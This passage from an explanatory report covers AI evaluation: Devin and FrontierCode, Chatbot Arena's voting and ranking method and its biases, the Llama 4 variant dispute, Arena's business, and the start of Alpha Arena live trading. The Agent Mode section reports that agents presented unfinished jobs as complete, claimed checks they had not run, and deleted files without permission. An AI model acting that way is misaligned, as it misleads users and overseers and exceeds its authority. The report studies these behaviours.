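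Cognition had substantial revenue to support its valuation in the later rounds. Riley (2026), in *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*, reported revenue of nearly $900 million in September. In its December announcement, Cognition (2026) put the figure at over $1.4 billion. Both figures are annualized, which means they scale recent revenue up to a full year. Investors valued the company at more than 50 times annualized revenue in both rounds, so its valuation rose roughly in proportion to revenue that autumn. Not all of the revenue growth since 2024 came from the original Devin, because Cognition bought the code editor Windsurf in July 2025 and later renamed it Devin Desktop.

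### Better agents and harder tests

Coding agents improved so much that SWE-bench stopped being useful for comparing the best of them. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that programmers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. By the end of 2025 the best models solved about 80% of them. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the tasks in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Cognition had described examples of both problems in its 2024 report.

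The rise in scores from about 14% to 80% overstates how much the agents improved. Some of it came from removing unfair tasks, and some may have come from models memorizing the answers.

Cognition responded to the weaknesses of existing benchmarks by building its own, FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. It tests whether the people who maintain a project would accept the AI's change. Code can pass every test and still be needlessly complicated, or alter parts of a program that nobody asked to change. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also set the grading standards, and a solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero.

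Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, used larger tasks and stricter standards. The maintainers' own solutions changed 67% more files on average than in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier version. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, had been close to the leaders on the earlier version but dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%, so its score on the easier tasks was a poor guide to its performance on larger ones. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2.

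Cognition sells coding tools and gains attention from a widely used benchmark, so it has an interest in FrontierCode. But it published a comparison of six models' scores across the two versions in which its own model came last, which is hard to explain as favouritism. Outside maintainers also wrote FrontierCode's tasks, whereas Cognition alone chose the job in the Upwork video.

Evidence about Devin itself still comes mostly from its maker, Cognition. The company says the number of Devin's code changes accepted each day rose 95% between September and December 2026, and that the bank Citi has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers. Accepted changes are better evidence than a demonstration, because somebody decided to use them. But the 95% figure does not show how many changes people rejected or how much correction the accepted ones needed.

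In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number set as a public challenge in cryptography. The factors were found with software developed and run with Devin. This result is easier to confirm because anyone can multiply the factors, but doing so does not show how much of the work Devin did and how much Lu did.

### False or premature?

The benchmark score was genuine, but the comparison with 1.96% exaggerated Devin's advantage. The broader claim that AI agents would soon do a large share of programming was premature in March 2024 but looks much more plausible now. Anyone who concluded from Brown's video or Answer.AI's trial that coding agents would never be useful would have made the same mistake as people who believed the launch, by treating performance at one moment as a lasting limit.

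The claim about Upwork was different because it described something Devin had supposedly already done. The job in the video did not support the claim, and later improvements to Devin cannot change that. Cognition may have had better examples than the one it chose to show.

The phrase "AI software engineer" is harder to judge, because Cognition never said which parts of an engineer's job Devin had to do. Besides writing code, engineers have to work out what a client needs. In October 2026, Cognition still listed inferring what users want among the weaknesses of AI models and called agentic software engineering "far from solved". The client in the Upwork job had stated the requirement plainly, but Cognition left out that part of the advertisement.

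## Chatbot Arena: how public votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in spring 2023, the public both sets the questions and judges the answers, whereas Cognition chose the job in Devin's launch video and ran the benchmark test itself. University researchers, many of them at UC Berkeley, started the site under the name LMSYS. According to AI Engineer's *Arena.ai*, their work led to a company in 2025, which changed its name from LMArena to Arena the next year. By Arena's count, visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

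### How a vote works

A visitor types any prompt. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so voters cannot simply favour a company they like. The site also discards conversations that mention a model or its maker by name, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), in which the site's creators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, describe the method.

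In 2023 people were starting to use chatbots for letters, advice and other work that has no single right answer, but most benchmarks consisted of fixed questions with known answers, often multiple-choice. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they leave out much of what people ask a chatbot, and public questions can end up in a model's training data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena submit new prompts every day. When Chiang and colleagues sorted these by topic, they found 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. Many prompts are repeats, though, and the site discards surplus copies of the most common ones, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

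The site asks voters to compare answers because thousands of strangers would be unlikely to apply the same standard if they scored each answer out of ten. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found good evidence for that choice. They studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that companies promise not to alter. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters often compared in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared on easy English prompts and among people who kept voting for at least a month, so harder questions or new voters are unlikely to explain it.

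Voters had become harder to please, probably because they had grown used to better chatbots, so a ranking based on scores out of ten would have made old models appear to get worse. But in 2024, when they cast most of these votes, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win percentage would be unfair, because a model could raise it by meeting weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. It gives each AI model one number, a rating, and chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The chance that model A beats model B is

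P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference matters. Adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction, so the site fixes the scale by giving one older model a set score. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 64%.

| Lead in points | Share of votes won | Direct votes needed to detect the lead |
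|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | About 50 |
| 35 | 55% | About 380 |
| 10 | 51% | About 4,600 |

The last column gives the number of battles between the two models needed for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, to shrink to the size of the lead. Ties count as half a win for each side. In practice the method needs fewer direct battles because it also uses the two models' results against other opponents. A model that leads by 10 points would still lose about 49 of every 100 battles with the runner-up, which is easy to forget when looking at a ranking.

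The site first used Elo, the chess system that adjusts a player's rating after every game. Bradley–Terry uses the same formula but fits all the votes at once, and Chiang and colleagues judged it better for statistical estimation. The choice of method can affect the order of the models. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study of four ranking methods, which could give different results from the same votes.

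Each rating has a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which votes were cast. The site used to rank a model by counting the models whose entire interval lay above its own and adding one, so several models could share first place. In November 2025, Arena began giving each model a unique rank and a "rank spread" showing the best and worst ranks the intervals allow. A model in third place, for example, might have a spread from first to sixth. Quoting only the rank can now hide a tie that the old table would have shown.

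Confidence intervals do not account for flaws in the method itself. Bradley–Terry assumes that one number describes a model against every opponent and on every kind of prompt, and an experiment by Chiang and colleagues suggests that this is a rough approximation. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-70b 30 prompts from each of several topics and had another AI model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on a game-programming topic but only 53% on film recommendations. If visitors asked for more film recommendations and less code, the gap between the two ratings would shrink even though neither model had changed.

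The ratings also depend on which models are paired. The site pairs models of similar strength more often, because it is hardest to tell which of them is better, and new models start with few votes. To keep common pairings from dominating the ratings, the site gives each vote less weight the more often its pairing occurs. Arena improved this correction in July 2025, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. But reweighting cannot update old votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site cited by Chen and colleagues, argues that past comparisons stop representing current performance as prompts shift and the site retires models.

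### What voters reward

A vote records which answer one person liked better, often after a quick read. Voters don't have to check whether either answer is true. They are also self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. In Chen and colleagues' data, the busiest 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of battles again. The students spent three to five minutes on each, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

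This test is weaker than it looks. Every battle matched GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model, and both groups usually picked GPT-4-Turbo, the voters in 76% to 81% of cases and the students in 83% to 89%. Leaving ties aside, two groups that picked it this often would agree on roughly 67% to 75% of battles even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. Both groups did name the same overall winner. But ranking the models at the top of a leaderboard requires voters to distinguish between models of almost equal strength, and the test included no such pair.

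Arena has since found that votes depend little on accuracy. In July 2026, it reported using AI agents that searched the web to check more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 battles. About 87% of the claims in ordinary chats were true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and most of the top models lost points when Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI and Grok models rose or held steady, Anthropic and Google models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Arena added a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but visitors had to switch it on.

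Length and formatting also win votes. In 2024 OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top, which surprised people who knew the larger models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its battles, particularly those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive layout full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

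That August the site introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. For each battle, the method measures how much longer one answer was, as a share of the two answers' combined length, and makes similar comparisons for headings, bold text and lists. It estimates how much each feature adds to the chance of winning and attributes the rest to the model. Length had the largest effect, about eight times that of lists, which came next.

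| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

The second set of ranks may also be wrong, because style control may take away credit that a model deserved. A worked solution to a maths problem, for example, is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

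Voters like a positive tone too. In a later analysis, Arena had an AI model label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except slightly negative ones. When the ranking also controlled for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. These results are only indirect evidence about flattery, because an answer can be cheerful without praising the user or agreeing with a mistake. The cheerful models may also have given better answers.

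A single ranking also hides differences between voters, though it is hard to tell how large they are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) made a separate ranking for each of 115 active users. The average correlation between these and the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo and only 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people. But these users had submitted an average of 59 prompts each, and the data covered 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times in the average user's battles. That is far too few to rank the models reliably, so even people with identical tastes would have produced very different rankings.

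### How easily the top place changes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough for one version of GPT-4 to replace another in first place. The new leader had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

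Huang and colleagues picked the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The two versions of GPT-4 had such close ratings that either could have come first by chance. Sports rankings can also be fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team. But close ratings don't fully explain the leaderboard's fragility, because rankings that took confidence intervals into account were sensitive too. In some of these, the sole leader lost that status after a small fraction of votes was removed.

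The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 questions with expert judges, was the hardest to change. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader, which they attribute to the expert judges and carefully written questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, so the leader probably had fewer close rivals.

Careless or dishonest votes can also distort the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. They also cite research showing that a small number of planted votes could change the top of the ranking. People can sometimes work out which model wrote an answer, which defeats the blind comparison. Researchers have proposed making voters identify themselves, limiting how fast they can vote and looking for suspicious patterns.

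Chiang and colleagues had already tried a statistical test that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They ran the test on 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At one setting, it caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter for conversations in which visitors try to make a model reveal its identity. Such conversations account for less than 4% of votes. In September, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual patterns. It is hard to know how many false votes still get through, since a careful cheat would mostly vote like everyone else.

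Much of this criticism depends on data that the site released. Chen, Huang, Gârbacea and their colleagues all used its public votes. Arena has also published the code behind its rankings, so outsiders can recalculate the ratings or try another method, which no one could do with Devin's launch videos. The site has more votes than most studies could collect, on questions that no AI company wrote. The voters usually don't know whose answers they are judging. A lead of 50 or 100 points based on thousands of votes is therefore good evidence that visitors prefer one chatbot to another. Other researchers have adopted the method for code completions and scientific questions, and *DSArena* (2026) extends it to complete data-science reports.

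### Agent Mode and measures beyond preference

A quick comparison works less well when a model has spent many steps building a website or analysing a company's accounts. In 2026 Arena introduced Agent Mode, in which a model can search the web, run commands and work with files. On 4 June it opened a leaderboard for these agents that does not use paired votes. The site assigns a model at random to each session and records what happens. Arena began with five signals:

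- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbers their complaints
- whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user points it out
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist

For each of the five signals, Arena compares a model's average result with the average across all models, then combines the differences into one score. Users are assigned models at random, so no model can score well just by attracting easier tasks. In one week users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% research. By 13 August the leaderboard covered almost 1.8 million sessions and 49 models. Arena (2026) also listed costs, which were not part of the chat ranking's scores. Claude Opus 5 had a net improvement of 12.2% at $1.78 a task, compared with 10.9% at $1.38 for GPT-5.6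 Sol.

Two of the signals were badly designed. The correction signal measured only what happened after a mistake, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to score, and a model that made none got no credit. The signal for failed commands had a similar flaw. Arena changed the first on 30 September and the second on 12 October, and many models' scores shifted.

The agent ranking still depends partly on users' approval, and users can miss problems here too. Arena found that agents sometimes presented a job as complete when part of it was undone. In October 2026 it launched an Alignment Index to detect this kind of deception, as well as unauthorised actions and false attribution. In 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they had not done.

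AI models also do more of the judging. An AI judge now decides whether a failed command was the agent's fault. In July, Arena began publishing scores from models trained on past human votes, for use while new votes accumulate. These scores are available quickly, but they carry over any preference for long or cheerful answers in the past votes. In September, Arena also reported that AI judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose them. Unless Arena corrects for this bias, a ranking that relies on one company's model as judge could favour that company's other models.

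## Chatbot Arena: how AI companies used the ranking and how it became a business

Voters on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer long, neatly formatted, cheerful answers, and an AI company can train a model to write such answers. In April 2025 Meta entered a model designed to please voters and released a different one to the public.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's press release highlighted the Chatbot Arena score of the more capable model, Maverick. The score of 1417 ranked second, just below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it belonged to a version of Maverick that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" and did not release.

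Meta had disclosed this, but not clearly. Its launch post, which the AI researcher Simon Willison copied onto his blog, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Few readers would have guessed that they could not download that version. Willison told The Verge that he regretted not reading the small print, and called the score "completely worthless to me".

A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The site, then called LMArena, said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to suit voters. But The Verge reported that Meta had not broken any explicit rule.

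LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also began testing the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

That rank makes the released model look worse than it was. Many models had almost the same score, so a small difference in rating could lower a model's rank by many places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people used for serious work, ranked below some older models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the released Maverick 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind the leader, DeepSeek's V3. But Maverick did badly on a test of long, complicated stories, where it scored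 28.1% on the longest texts and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Neither Maverick's second place nor its 32nd place on Chatbot Arena would have helped a developer much in choosing a model for long documents.

When The Decoder switched on style control, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Style control does not adjust for tone or emojis, so it probably missed part of what made the model popular. The experimental version may also have given better answers.

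### Private tests before a launch

Companies could test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and regular visitors enjoyed trying them. But few people knew how many versions a company might test before a single launch. Shivalika Singh and colleagues published an estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the end of April 2025. They assembled records of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find private tests, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and asked codenamed models who had made them.

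"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 27 models to Meta, all from the month before Llama 4 came out, and ten to Google. It also found 16 more Meta models on the site's separate leaderboard for questions about images. It traced no models to a university. Some of these attributions may be mistaken because a model can misidentify its maker, but Arena did not dispute the count for Meta in its reply.

Eight of the 13 researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes on the leaderboard. The other five worked at universities and a non-profit institute. The researchers disclosed in the paper that they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Cohere's interest is a reason for caution about the paper's harsher language, such as its charge that the leading companies' conduct was "a new low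 for the AI research field", but it does little to discredit the finding about Meta's 27 models.

The paper claimed the site had an "unstated policy" that favoured certain companies. Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests the old version had not made this clear.

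Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any provider could submit as many models as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to the paper, Cohere had never tested a model privately before the study, and only learned that others did when it asked why its own model appeared so rarely. The same rule may well have applied to everyone, but a university team that didn't know private testing was possible could not benefit from it.

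### The value of picking the best score

Arena first responded that it published a score only for the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because a company could still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. This selective reporting raises the published score even when all the variants are equally good.

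Suppose a company tests 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1300. With roughly 1,000 votes apiece, each measured rating has a standard error of about 10 points, which means that it typically misses the true value by about that much. Some variants score above 1300 by luck and some below. On average, the best measured score is

best score ≈ true rating + c × standard error

where c depends on the number of variants and is the average highest value among that many random draws from a bell curve. For 27 variants c is about 2.0, so the company can expect a best score of about 1320.

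| Variants tested | c | Average error in best score, standard error 10 | Average error in best score, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points | 11 points |

Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This agrees fairly well with the calculation, because 3,000 votes give a standard error of five or six points. The paper's figures were much larger. One passage gave a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gave about 50 from testing 20. These two figures are hard to reconcile, and Arena reasonably objected that they came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores.

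A 20-point advantage means winning only about 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the higher score benefits from that noise.

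Real variants also differ in quality. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger Aya model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, and nine models ranked between them. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation, the top score will be, on average, about 28 points above the group mean. About half of that lead comes from luck and half from a real advantage with voters.

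New votes gradually remove the part of a score gain that came from luck. Arena argued that any lasting gain must therefore come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. The argument holds only if the variant that voters like most is also the best for other purposes. Meta, for example, released a different version from the one it had entered.

### Prompts, votes and retired models

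Companies also gain data from testing. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to the model. A company whose model runs on another firm's servers may get only the public data, or can ask for 20% of the data on its own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the startup Reka ever took part in more than 3.3%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience, and that the largest companies often had several of them.

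The two sides also seemed to disagree about the share of battles that went to open models, but their totals were close. Arena said the paper put the share at 8.8% and that the correct figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. The paper had a separate category for open-weight models, whose makers let people download the finished model but may keep the training data and code private. With both categories included, the paper's figure was about 39%.

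To see whether the data could help a company, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
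|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The extra data made the model much better at the kind of question people ask on the site but did not make it more knowledgeable.

Arena objected that the experiment involved no human votes and so could not show a gain on the real leaderboard. ArenaHard's rankings closely match those of human voters, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that figure comes from models trained in the usual ways. The match may be weaker for a model trained on the site's own prompts. A leading model would also probably gain less than the small one in the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that the data is valuable, but it cannot show how much any company's rank depended on that data.

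A test with new questions every day can still be partly predictable. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

The paper's last complaint was about retired models. The site listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. These included 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a smaller gap than the paper's language suggests.

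The researchers also simulated how retiring a model affects a ranking. Four models faced mostly one type of task and then mostly another, and retiring one of them halfway through changed the final order. But the researchers had given the models very uneven abilities across the two types. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first type and only 20% of the time on the second. The effect is probably smaller on the real site, where the mix of prompts shifts more gradually.

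### How Arena changed its rules

Arena accepted some of the criticism. In its 2025 policy, published under the name LMArena, it said openly that companies could test several variants, and from 15 June that year it kept a public list of retired models.

The rules Arena (2026) updated on 30 April address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. It then has two weeks to release it. If the company misses the deadline or releases a different version, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. Under these rules, Maverick would have lost second place as soon as Arena established that the versions differed.

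Arena did less about selective reporting. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every variant's score and suggested limiting each company to three variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows multiple variants. Arena shares the results for unreleased models privately with the company, then removes the models from the site. If the company later releases a model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

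In its 2025 reply, Arena proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes for companies that tested more than ten models at once. If the site combined those with 2,000 votes from before the release, the error due to luck would fall by about half. Using only the new votes for the rating would eliminate that error.

Willison suggested a simpler remedy, a footnote beside the top model with the number of variants its maker had tested and their scores. Readers could then judge how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

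The site's visitors also do a lot of unpaid work for companies still developing their models. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Up to 80% may therefore include an unreleased one, though the actual share could be much lower. Arena argues that companies already compare many versions privately, and that testing them on the site gives the public early access and some influence over which ones companies pursue.

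### Why companies want the top place

New models appear almost every day, and most people cannot tell the leading ones apart by trying them. A high place on a well-known leaderboard is easy to put in a headline. In *Gaming the Arena*, Hind (2025) uses the term "arena-ization" for the growing habit of judging AI models through public battles between them. Hind argues that companies take part to attract the attention they need, inside and outside the AI community, to expand and sell their products. The argument rests on a close study of LMArena as a platform. It explains the companies' motives well but does not measure how many customers or investors a high rank brings.

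AI companies behave as if first place on Chatbot Arena matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their ranks when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and betting markets have paid out according to which company leads. On 14 November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place. A new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model retook the lead the next day. Because a week is too short to build a new model, Singh and colleagues inferred that Google had been testing several versions at once.

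Users' choices can differ considerably from the ranking. In April 2025 Willison's preferred model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 20th on Chatbot Arena but first by volume of text processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested using OpenRouter's figures as an additional ranking, since its customers have real work to do and good reason to choose well. Those figures are also biased, because cheap or free models attract more use and one very large customer can change the rankings.

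Edwin Chen, who founded the data company Surge AI, argues that Chatbot Arena voters skim two answers for a few seconds and pick the flashier one. As a result, he says, companies that chase the ranking train their models to give impressive answers instead of true ones. Surge says it reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

Surge has a commercial reason to say this, because it sells AI companies the judgements of people it selects and pays. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says the two firms compete "for the same dollar". The Berkeley students who checked votes for Chiang and colleagues agreed with the voters far more often than Surge did, although they had the easier task of comparing a strong model with a weak one. But Arena's own fact-checking in 2026 also supports the general complaint, since it found that voters' favourites were only slightly more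 accurate than other models.

### Selling tests to the companies on the leaderboard

The site's founders set up a company, LMArena, in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 dispute. In May it announced $100 million in seed (early-stage) funding. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money. In September the company launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with the site's users.

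| Date | Event | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million raised | About $570 million | No paid service yet |
| September 2025 | AI Evaluations launched | | |
| January 2026 | $150 million raised | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | Revenue milestone announced | | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million raised | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The May 2025 valuation is estimated from SiliconANGLE's (2026) report that the company's value had tripled by January. The later figures come from The Next Web's report and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Between January and October, Arena's revenue more than tripled but its valuation did not quite double, so investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue.

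By June 2026 Arena was earning about $8 million a month. Customers pay for what they use, so they can cut their spending at any time. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, points out that Arena's income therefore depends on how actively AI companies test and release models.

This gives Arena two reasons to be lenient. According to Felicis, an investor that helped lead the January round, the world's leading model developers use the paid service, so the companies Arena ranks are also its customers. Arena also earns more when those companies run more tests. Arena might lose goodwill by strictly limiting private variants, and it might lose income if companies responded by testing less.

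Many of Arena's investors have stakes in the companies it ranks. The October round was led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, which has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, which has also invested in OpenAI.

None of this shows that a company has bought a better rank, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Arena sells to competing companies that would notice if it favoured one of them, and a leaderboard that people thought was for sale would soon be worthless. Visitors' votes decide the ranking, and outsiders can recalculate it from the code and data that Arena releases. When LMArena announced its seed funding, it promised "a neutral, trustworthy platform without exclusivity" and said that making money should never undermine the community's trust.

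A subtler problem is that Arena helps companies do better on its own test. In the seed announcement, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed called the site's data "an indispensable ingredient to how frontier labs improve their products". Moore meant this as praise, but it also supports a concern that *The Leaderboard Illusion* raises, that companies with more of the data can tune their models to the site's voters. This may make the models better, but a company that pays to learn what voters like has an advantage on the leaderboard over an equally good rival that does not, even if Arena treats both fairly.

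Arena now wants people to rely on it for more than measuring popularity. When it announced its October funding, it said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use and behaves as people expect, and that it was taking on this role. The first version of its Alignment Index ranked 27 models, with several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

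The index avoids one weakness of the chat ranking because it can detect a deleted file even if the user is satisfied. But Arena decides what counts as a violation, whereas visitors decide which answer wins on the chat leaderboard, so Arena's independence from its customers matters more for the index. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena left private battles out of the data it released, so outsiders could recalculate the scores of public models but could not see how many unreleased versions had done worse.

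## Alpha Arena: AI models trading with real money

In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let the public watch them trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days. It named the contest Alpha Arena, after the finance term for returns above the market's. Voters on Chatbot Arena can prefer a wrong answer because it is pleasant, but a good explanation doesn't change a loss in a trading account.

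People usually test a trading strategy by running it on past prices, but a language model may have learned in training how those prices later moved. Live trading avoids this problem because the model can't have seen future prices. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, by the finance professor Michael Sury, describes research in which AI trading agents earned extraordinary returns on historical data, but the best of them lost half their performance or more on data from after their training.

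### The rules of the first season

The models traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. A perpetual future is a contract with no end date that lets a trader bet on an asset's price rising or falling without owning the asset. Leverage means betting with borrowed money, so at tenfold leverage a 1% price move changes the trader's stake by 10%.

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the harness sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and standard market indicators for six cryptocurrencies every two to three minutes, along with the state of its account. The model could bet on a price rise or fall, or hold or close a position. For a new bet, it also chose the size and leverage, gave a confidence score, and set the prices at which it would take a profit or cut a loss.

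All six models received the same instructions and data. They had no news and no record of their earlier decisions, and they could not add to an open position. All except the winner, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, ran with the most extended reasoning their makers offered.

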